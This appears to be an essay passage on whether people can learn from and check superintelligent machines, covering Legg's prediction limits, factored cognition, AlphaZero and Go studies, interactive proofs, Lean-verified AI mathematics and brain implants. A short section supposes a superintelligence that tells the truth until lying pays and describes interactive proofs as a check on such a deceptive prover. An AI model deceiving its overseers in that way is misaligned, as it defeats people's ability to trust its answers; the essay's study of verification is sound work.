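Few tasks require checking every possible answer. The number of possible routes through 85,900 points has more than 380,000 digits, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route for a problem of that size from computer chip design. They used mathematics to rule out vast numbers of routes at once. No one knows whether methods like theirs could work quickly for every problem of this type. If a superintelligence did much better than people at such problems, it would be mostly because it had better methods rather than a faster processor, and people might be able to learn those methods.

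### A limit that more time would not remove

Shane Legg, who helped to devise the universal measure of intelligence, proved that some learning is out of reach however much time and memory a mind has. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers a predictor, a program that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and guesses the next. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. Complexity, K, again means the length of the shortest program in bits. Legg's theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

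K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or on the predictor. Powerful general predictors therefore have to be complex themselves.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s in which every digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a very simple predictor might guess 0 first and afterwards guess that the last digit will repeat. It guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The resulting sequence, 101010 and so on forever, is about as simple as a sequence can be, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. A program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that could learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be at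 least about that complex itself. Otherwise, the same construction would produce a sequence within that level that it could not learn.

If a brain is a predictor of this kind, and the limit of 50 terabytes is right, then there is some sequence, with a complexity not much above 50 terabytes, that the person could never learn to predict. More blank paper would not help, because Legg's predictors already have unlimited storage. Lessons from a superintelligence could take the person past the limit, because they could add information that the brain did not have. This fits Deutsch's emphasis on knowledge better than what he says about adding memory.

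The theorem does not show that there are explanations people cannot understand. The sequence that a given person cannot predict consists of the opposite of whatever they predict, and they could understand this perfectly and still keep guessing wrong. The theorem also does not rule out simple minds learning particular sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, one short program can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block of digits, even if the block is random and a billion digits long.

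Legg also proved that one short program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate reasonably quickly. The sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute, even for a superintelligence. The short program is impractical, however, because after seeing only 100 digits it would need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps to predict the next one. The theorem also applies to the superintelligence, at a higher level of complexity.

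Another theorem in the same work shows that, above a certain n, no one can prove that a particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg thinks this threshold would be around 1,000 in reasonable systems of mathematics. Both people and machines would have to discover such programs by experiment.

### Making one idea out of many

People get round the limits of working memory by chunking, which means treating several familiar items as one. For example, the letters F, B and I take up one place in working memory instead of three for someone who has heard of the agency. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to set it up from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt and a beginner about four, because the master saw a few familiar groups where the beginner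 saw separate pieces. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even then.

Training can greatly increase how much a person can recall. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues (1980) studied a student who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. A keen runner, he remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he could repeat only about six. His working memory had not grown, but he had learned to combine several digits into each item he held there. This is a strong example of Deutsch's point that knowledge can make up for limited hardware.

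Chunking hides the relations between the things inside a chunk, though. Halford gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat speed as one quantity and relate it to fuel consumption and road conditions, but she has to unpack the chunk to consider how speed depends on distance and time. Chunking works well if the things inside a chunk affect everything else only through their combined effect, as distance and time do here. If distance and time each interacted separately with the fuel and the road, treating them as speed would leave out information she needed.

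Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that most complex systems in nature are made of units whose parts affect one another much more strongly than they affect anything outside the unit, as when cells form organs and organs form animals. He suggested that this is because systems built up from stable smaller units evolve much faster than systems that have to come together all at once. But he added that if there are important complex systems without this structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. A trained neural network might be one, since nobody designed its parts to be separable. The difficulty of understanding such systems seems to me a more likely problem for Deutsch than the brain's speed or storage, because it would remain even if people had plenty of both.

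### Dividing a thought among many people

Writing and computers remove some limits. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but any schoolchild can do it on paper. Neither writing nor computers increase the number of variables a person can relate at once. A team might get around that limit if no member had to relate more than a few variables at once.

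The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of this idea, and the research non-profit Ought set out to test it under the name "factored cognition". The hypothesis is that people can split even very hard thinking into small pieces, each of which someone can do without seeing the rest. If so, ordinary people could together form a collective superintelligence, at least for problems that someone knows how to divide.

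In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought wrote arguments of one to five steps for true and false claims about film reviews. They showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps, and asked whether it was sound. Combining the judgements exposed some of the bad arguments, because participants spotted an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about the same step, and the Ought team called the method brittle even for arguments this short. If people cannot reliably check such short arguments this way, they seem far from being able to check a proof with a million steps, though better instructions and more practice might help.

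Researchers have since given most of the pieces to language models. Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought (2023) had models answer questions about scientific papers, looked for the step at which the reasoning failed, and split that step into smaller ones. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent on questions about the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38 to 69 per cent on a standard set of questions about papers on language processing. However, the researchers could see the whole process and redesign it, so this is stronger evidence that careful division of labour helps than that workers can succeed when they see only their own piece.

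Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used such workers in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system chose each move by a vote among several calls to a language model, each given little more than the current position and the general strategy. It made no mistakes. Voting therefore dealt with the kind of unreliability seen in Ought's participants, but the puzzle has a known strategy and every move is easy. Discovering a strategy may be much harder to divide.

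Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a task with no such strategy, summarising whole novels. A model summarised short passages, then combined the summaries into shorter ones until one remained. The people who trained it could judge each piece without reading the book. Readers who knew the books rated about 5 per cent of the final summaries as highly as an average human-written one. Many of the others read like lists of events. The summary of each passage had left out some of the details that connected it to the rest of the book, and anyone who saw only that passage could not have known they were important.

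About a hundred mathematicians divided a problem on a larger scale when they classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Their proof runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. A specialist can follow the overall strategy and, given time, check any part of the proof, but hardly anyone has read all of it. The project's leaders announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but one part was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the repair in 2004, and it took about 1,200 pages.

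## Learning from stronger machines and checking their answers

Harris's alien is still hypothetical, but people can already take lessons from machines that beat every human at chess and Go, and these games show how much people can learn from a stronger player. In 2026 AI systems also began to produce research mathematics faster than mathematicians could read it. This work shows how far people can check an answer they do not yet understand.

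### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Much of what it learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the numbers inside the network.

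Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts in another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This result shows only that familiar concepts are hard to find in the deeper layers. They call what they found there alien, but nobody has shown that the network uses concepts that are alien in the stricter sense, meaning that no one could translate them into human terms.

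Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The 2025 journal version describes all four as current or former holders of world titles.

Each layer of the network represents a position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a set of weights. Multiplying the numbers by these weights and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that its search had considered. At every step, the concept should score higher in the chosen line than in the worse one if the plan was to bring something about, and lower if the plan was to prevent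 something.

Suppose the network described each position with only three numbers.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 2, 5, 1 | 1, 6, 1 |
| Second step | 4, 5, 2 | 1, 4, 3 |

Only the first number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so the weights 1, 0 and 0 pick out a possible concept. Other weights would also work, but the method favours sets with few nonzero weights, so that each concept leaves out irrelevant information. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 numbers. They chose it because AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways in that layer than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857).

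This procedure produces many candidates, including ideas players already know and patterns that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since whatever explained the difference was probably advanced. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The pupil was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. It chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same pupil on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

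The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

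Each grandmaster studied three or four of the surviving concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
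|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth gained only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and call it statistically significant. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence of improvement. If the ten concepts whose scores changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about one time in nine.

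A larger problem is that the study included a control condition for the machine pupils but not for the grandmasters. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the final test. If they had improved as much, the lesson would have been general, such as "look for strange moves". Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that grandmasters already look for strange moves. They also mention that the later puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

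### A bishop's detour

In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move, which seems to be all the detour achieves, weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, losing nine points of material and gaining six by the usual count. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

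Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation of one position. The concept that links this puzzle to the others is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues say it involves exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals and improving the placement of pieces, but they admit this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Players can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples even when nobody can fully put it into words.

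The scores show that the grandmasters came closer to matching AlphaZero's choices, but not that they chose the moves for the same reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that an explanation of a neural network can predict the network's outputs correctly even though its steps don't match what happens inside the network. A grandmaster might also find AlphaZero's move by different reasoning, and the difference wouldn't matter for playing chess. Deutsch would even consider this the normal way to learn, since he thinks pupils rebuild an idea by guessing.

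The teachability filter makes the study much less informative about the limits of human understanding. If AlphaZero has concepts that nobody can learn from examples, the filter probably removed them, along with a great deal of noise. No one knows how much of the discarded 97.6 per cent was noise. The filter also tested concepts on another version of AlphaZero, so passing did not guarantee that a person could learn them. The grandmasters' results show that people can probably learn some of the machine's ideas, but not how large a share. Nor do they test Explanatory Optimism, the assumption that people can understand everything important in such a network.

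### Professional Go after 2016

Go offers a much larger sample. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) recall in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Within about a year of the match, players could study at home with programs of similar strength.

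Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's own choice would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the move scores 97 out of 100. The program has to be stronger than the players, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out, because a program of human strength could not recognise an improvement on its own play.

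The quality of professional moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier in their games. Shin and colleagues define a novel move as the first move that makes a game's sequence different from any earlier one. The table, calculated from their results, shows average move quality in percentage points relative to familiar moves before the programs arrived.

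| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, moves that departed from known play were usually slightly worse than known moves. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared. The figures are averages over many players and positions, and they are consistent with two explanations. Professionals may have learned better principles from the programs and used them to invent good moves, or they may have memorised the programs' moves.

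Shin and colleagues tested the second explanation in several ways. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the quality of the remaining moves also rose. Quality rose between the 21st and 50th moves too, although by the 21st move 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would have run out. To see whether players were copying the programs' inventions, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between machines to the records, dating them just before AlphaGo's victory. This barely changed the increase in novelty.

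These tests make it very unlikely that professionals only memorised whole games, but they don't rule out copying on a smaller scale. A Go player can learn a sequence for one corner and use it when the rest of the board is new. Strong programs also differ, so a move copied from one of them may be nearly as good as KataGo's first choice without matching it. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that copying explains at least part of what happened, because agreement between human and machine moves rose steeply once the programs became public in 2017.

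Other studies give better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on expert players, describes a natural experiment in South Korea. Professionals doing military service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so the programs may not explain the whole difference. The review also reports that Choi and colleagues found a gain of about two percentage points within two years of the first free program, with the largest gains among younger players. Younger players may be quicker both to memorise and to change their ideas, so this result fits either explanation.

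Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that the programs affected which opening moves players chose only modestly and briefly. This does not contradict Shin and colleagues, because Beheim concentrated on the first two moves of each game, and players can begin the same way but play the next 50 moves differently. He also gives an example of copying that did not involve computers. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a reply that had been growing in popularity and winning a respectable share of games. It vanished from professional play soon afterwards, although most professionals presumably had no proof that he was right.

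Records of moves cannot show whether players have new explanations or just better habits. Researchers could learn more by asking professionals why a program's move works, then changing a few stones and asking whether it still works. Someone who had only copied the move would often fail, for much the same reason that the child in the card-colouring game would not know what to do when a third card appeared. Even so, the improvement in professional Go counts against the bleakest version of Harris's analogy, because a chicken would not get better at quantum computation however many lessons it was shown.

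### How to check a liar who knows more

Sometimes people only need to know whether a machine's answer is right. They can rely on its record of past answers, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies. A good record also gives little protection against a superintelligence that tells the truth until a lie becomes worthwhile. Computer scientists have found a stronger check that works even when the machine is far more capable than the person checking it and may be lying.

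In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a checker who has limited time but can toss coins in secret. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised the standard example in the 1980s. It uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the dots of one gives the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling. Confirming that they differ seems to require the checker to rule out every relabelling, and 20 dots can be relabelled in more than two billion billion ways.

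A few questions can replace that search:

1. The checker tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to identify which graph it came from.
4. The checker compares the answer with the coin and rejects the prover's claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles, so both have six dots and six lines. The coin flip selects the triangles, which the checker shuffles and sends as the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. The prover finds that dots 1, 4 and 6 form one triangle and dots 2, 3 and 5 form another, and gives the right answer. A capable prover can do this every time when the two graphs have different structures.

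Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. A shuffled hexagon could equally well have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess how the coin fell, however intelligent it is. It has a one-half chance of surviving each round, and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving 20. The checker can add rounds until the remaining doubt is negligible.

With graphs of thousands of dots, the checker could become almost certain that the two graphs differ without knowing how. No step of the test requires the checker to follow the prover's reasoning, so the test clearly separates checking an answer from following an explanation.

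### What can be checked this way

The method applies to much more than graphs. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved the theorem IP = PSPACE, which states that two sets of yes-or-no questions are identical. IP is the set of questions that a prover can settle for a checker in this way, when the checker's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can settle when its memory use is limited in the same way, however long it takes.

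The board game Hex shows how much this covers. Players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A computer can work out whether the player to move in a given position can force a win by exploring one line of play at a time. It needs little memory because it can reuse the same memory for each line, but on a large board it might take longer than the age of the universe. By Shamir's theorem, a prover that knew the answer could convince a person with an ordinary computer in a manageable number of steps, even if the person didn't understand the winning strategy.

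The proof turns such a question into algebra, where random tests catch lies efficiently. Two different straight lines cross at most once. If a prover gives the wrong line and the checker compares it with the right one at a point chosen at random from a thousand, the checker misses the lie at most one time in a thousand. Shamir's method uses curves and asks the prover a series of questions. Each lie requires another in the next answer, until the checker can test the last answer directly.

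The theorem assumes that the prover can find the answer, and for many questions in PSPACE even a superintelligence might never find it. Other questions, including the halting problem, are outside PSPACE. A machine can sometimes prove that a particular program will run forever, but no interactive proof of this kind works for every program.

Most questions that people would want to ask a superintelligence cannot be stated formally, so no protocol can establish that a drug is safe, that a law is fair or that a theory of ageing is true. An official deciding whether to switch on a machine-designed reactor could check that the safety calculation follows from a model of the reactor, but would need measurements and judgement to tell whether the real steel and coolant will behave as they do in the model.

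### Correct, correctly stated and understood

Mathematics is the best place to try out formal checking because mathematicians can state their claims exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step is explicit enough for a fairly small program to check. People can therefore check a machine's proof of any length without trusting the machine. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues recommend having language models write proofs in Lean because the models' informal mathematics is unreliable.

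A proof that passes can still disappoint in other ways.

| What someone may want to know | How to find out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Run it through Lean | A sign error makes a step invalid |
| Does the formal statement say what was meant? | Have a specialist compare it with the original question | A missing condition changes the question |
| Does anyone understand why the result holds? | See whether people can explain the proof and use its ideas | Nobody can follow the argument |

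A small mistake in formalizing a problem can change the question. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If someone left out the condition "above two" when writing it in Lean, a machine could immediately refute the statement, because two is not the sum of two primes. The refutation would be correct, but it wouldn't settle the original conjecture.

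People can fail to understand why a result is true even when both the proof and the statement are right. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a machine could check from beginning to end, which removed any reasonable doubt. But a list of cases gives people little sense of why four colours are always enough.

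Lean cannot be used to determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

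Claims about AI's ability in mathematics became much stronger in 2026. In February OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems that specialists had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review. In August the company released ten more results, each on a problem that had been open for at least a decade, this time with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that none of these proofs contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, and people helped to write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* noted that specialists still had to check the translation.

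The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each solution but had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. By September Anthropic and Google had also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which puzzles computers can solve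 even approximately, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had not confirmed either claim at publication, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had to rely on ordinary review for the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays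 OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 do not establish the error rate, because nobody could have reviewed most of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors that might be serious. He was mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Checking one of these could take a specialist months, so the model can produce claims far faster than people can test them by reading.

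Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the model solves most of the hard problems it attempts or only a small, favourable selection. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised. A model that can choose its own questions can more easily produce an impressive number of answers.

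The results have been harder to understand than to check with Lean. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The same mathematician asked another OpenAI model about one of the best-known results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. That reply is weak evidence by itself, because a model's assessment of a proof needs checking as much as the proof does.

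The baffled colleague, whom Harris could cite as an early sign of the gap he fears, may have struggled with the writing rather than the idea. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data, and their quality varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University compared some of them to rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Mathematicians have often taken years to turn a colleague's tangled first proof into something students can learn. They may do the same here, and OpenAI has promised workshops and better explanations to help them.

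A useful sign of success would be a mathematician using an idea from one of the proofs to solve a different problem without asking the model. That is a harder test than the grandmasters faced, because it requires more than recognising another example of the same pattern. If specialists worked for decades on a proof that Lean had accepted, with the model available to answer their questions, and still could not explain why the theorem was true, that would be stronger evidence against Deutsch's claim than any argument about chimpanzees so far.

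The claimed solution to part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, illustrates another difficulty with using this mathematics to test whether people can follow a mind that developed separately from theirs. OpenAI said in September that the model had needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Whether or not the allegation is true, models of this kind learn from an enormous amount of human mathematics, so people should expect to recognise many of the models' ideas. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so its concepts are a better test, but they concern only chess.

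## Enhancing humans or merging them with machines

Deutsch told Harris that the technology for building better computers will, in the long run, also produce better brain implants, so whatever improves AIs will improve people too. If he is right, machines cannot keep a permanent lead in speed or memory. A mathematician who now needs months to check one of OpenAI's manuscripts might do it in an afternoon with a faster brain.

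He gave Patel a slightly different version. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast. This covers two separate proposals. One is to use the technology to build faster parts for a brain. The other is to connect the computer to a person and let it do some of the thinking, which makes the person faster only if the computer's work counts as the person's own. Otherwise, the person is like a company director who hires a brilliant assistant and gets more done without becoming cleverer.

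### One year ahead

Harris objected that his machine, thinking a million times faster than people, would be about 20,000 years of thought ahead within a week. Deutsch replied that it would first be only one year ahead, then at some point 5,000 and 10,000, and that at one year it would want to take people along. Even at five years, people could adopt the machine's ideas if they were better, and talk it out of them if they were worse. Therefore only a difference in hardware could create a gap between them, and he expects people to have the same hardware.

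Harris pointed out that all of this might happen in minutes or hours. The arithmetic supports him if the machine starts at full speed.

| Machine's speed compared with a person's | Time until it is a year of thought ahead | Cost of an hour's teaching, in the machine's own time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 hours |
| 10 times | 6 weeks | 10 hours |
| 1,000 times | 9 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 114 years |

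At the highest speed, the machine gets a year ahead while a person is still reading the first paragraph of its ideas. The machine could slow down to teach, or leave a small part of itself behind as a tutor, but only if its goals gave it a reason to.

Deutsch answered that technology that makes this happen over years will come before technology that makes it happen in minutes, and that people will be able to use the earlier technology in their brains. In his view, the world passes through the rows of the table in order, and people speed up along with the machines. The argument depends on how long each stage lasts and on whether implants improve as fast as computers.

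People without implants might keep up for a while with a machine ten times as fast as they are, if it taught well, because learning an idea is usually quicker than discovering it. A physics student covers in four years a good part of what physicists took more than three centuries after Newton to work out, which is roughly 80 times as fast. Even that figure is generous, since students learn a small selection that generations of teachers have simplified. People could hardly keep up with a machine a thousand times as fast.

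The claim that only hardware could create a gap between people and machines is harder to accept. Two friends with similar brains can spend five years in rival political movements and find that neither can persuade the other of anything. Deutsch thinks that people differ mainly in their knowledge. Differences in knowledge could also create a gap between people and machines, and faster neurons would not close it.

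### Which comes first

Harris also asked what would happen if superhuman AI turned out to be easier to build than implants that link a brain to it. People might even need a superintelligence to tell them how to make the link. By then they might have "an angry little god in a box" whose goals had diverged from their own.

Deutsch thought this timing a bit implausible but accepted it for the sake of argument. He then compared the machine's values to those our descendants might hold in 20,000 years. We might find those values horrible, he said, and be wrong. Harris thought the machine would be worse than such descendants, because people would have to live alongside it now and because it might not be conscious. The discussion had moved on to values, and Deutsch gave no further reason to expect the implants in time.

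The history of computing gives some support to Harris. In 1945 the ENIAC computer could do about 5,000 additions a second, far more than any person. Nearly six decades later, in 2004, a paralysed man in the BrainGate trial, an early study of brain implants, began moving a computer cursor through electrodes in his brain. In between, people got enormous benefits from computers through keyboards and screens. Deutsch can count computers used this way as additions to the mind, as he does pencil and paper. But an engineer who can do vastly more sums with a laptop than with a slide rule may still take just as long to see why a bridge design will fail.

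Computer engineers can also test a chip and try another the same afternoon. Implant designers need surgeons, volunteers, regulators and years of follow-up, and nobody fully understands the signals they are trying to read. The same advance in electronics will probably reach a data centre long before it reaches a brain. This delay counts against Deutsch's expectation that the add-ons will be ready when people need them, but it doesn't refute his claim about what is possible in principle, because no law of physics requires it.

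### The moving target

Even if implants and faster machines arrive together, the same technology might help the machine more than the brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom says that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because machine hardware can ultimately process far more information than even an enhanced biological cortex. He expects enhancement to make machines overtake people sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours it because he would like more competent people to be in charge when that happens.

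A rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967 helps to explain the problem. When engineers speed up one part of a job, the part they have not touched soon takes up nearly all the time. Suppose an implant works a million times as fast as neurons and takes over a share p of somebody's thinking, while neurons do the rest at their usual pace, one after the other. The person as a whole then thinks faster by a factor of

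1 / ((1 − p) + p/1,000,000)

| Share of the thinking done by the implant | How much faster the person thinks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 999 times |

If an implant computes a million times faster than neurons, a person using it would have to leave no more than about a millionth of the work to neurons to reach half the implant's speed. A machine with the same chips and no neurons would run at full speed from the start.

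In chess, the skill a person needs to improve on a computer's play has already risen. For some years, a person and a program together could beat either alone. In 2005, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner as skilled as those of earlier years adds little.

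Members of a reading group made a similar point in the discussion under *SRG 4*, their summary of the second chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One argued that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better AI. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

All this makes it hard for people to match a machine, but following its explanations is easier. Someone who thinks at a tenth of the machine's speed can still get to every idea, as long as humans can understand each one. But the delay keeps growing, because the machine's first year of thought takes ten years to retrace and its first decade takes a century.

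### Bostrom's doubts about implants

Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence and thinks brain implants are an unlikely one, partly for medical reasons. Surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and electrodes can move. He also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, colour naming and verbal memory. People with a severe disability may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a large benefit in return, and Bostrom points out that they can get most of the likely benefits from a desktop computer.

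Safer surgery would weaken that part of the case, but not his argument about bottlenecks. By his figures, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. An implant that delivered more data would not make anyone think or learn much faster unless engineers upgraded the rest of the brain to use it. That would mean building an artificial general intelligence, which they could just as easily house outside the skull.

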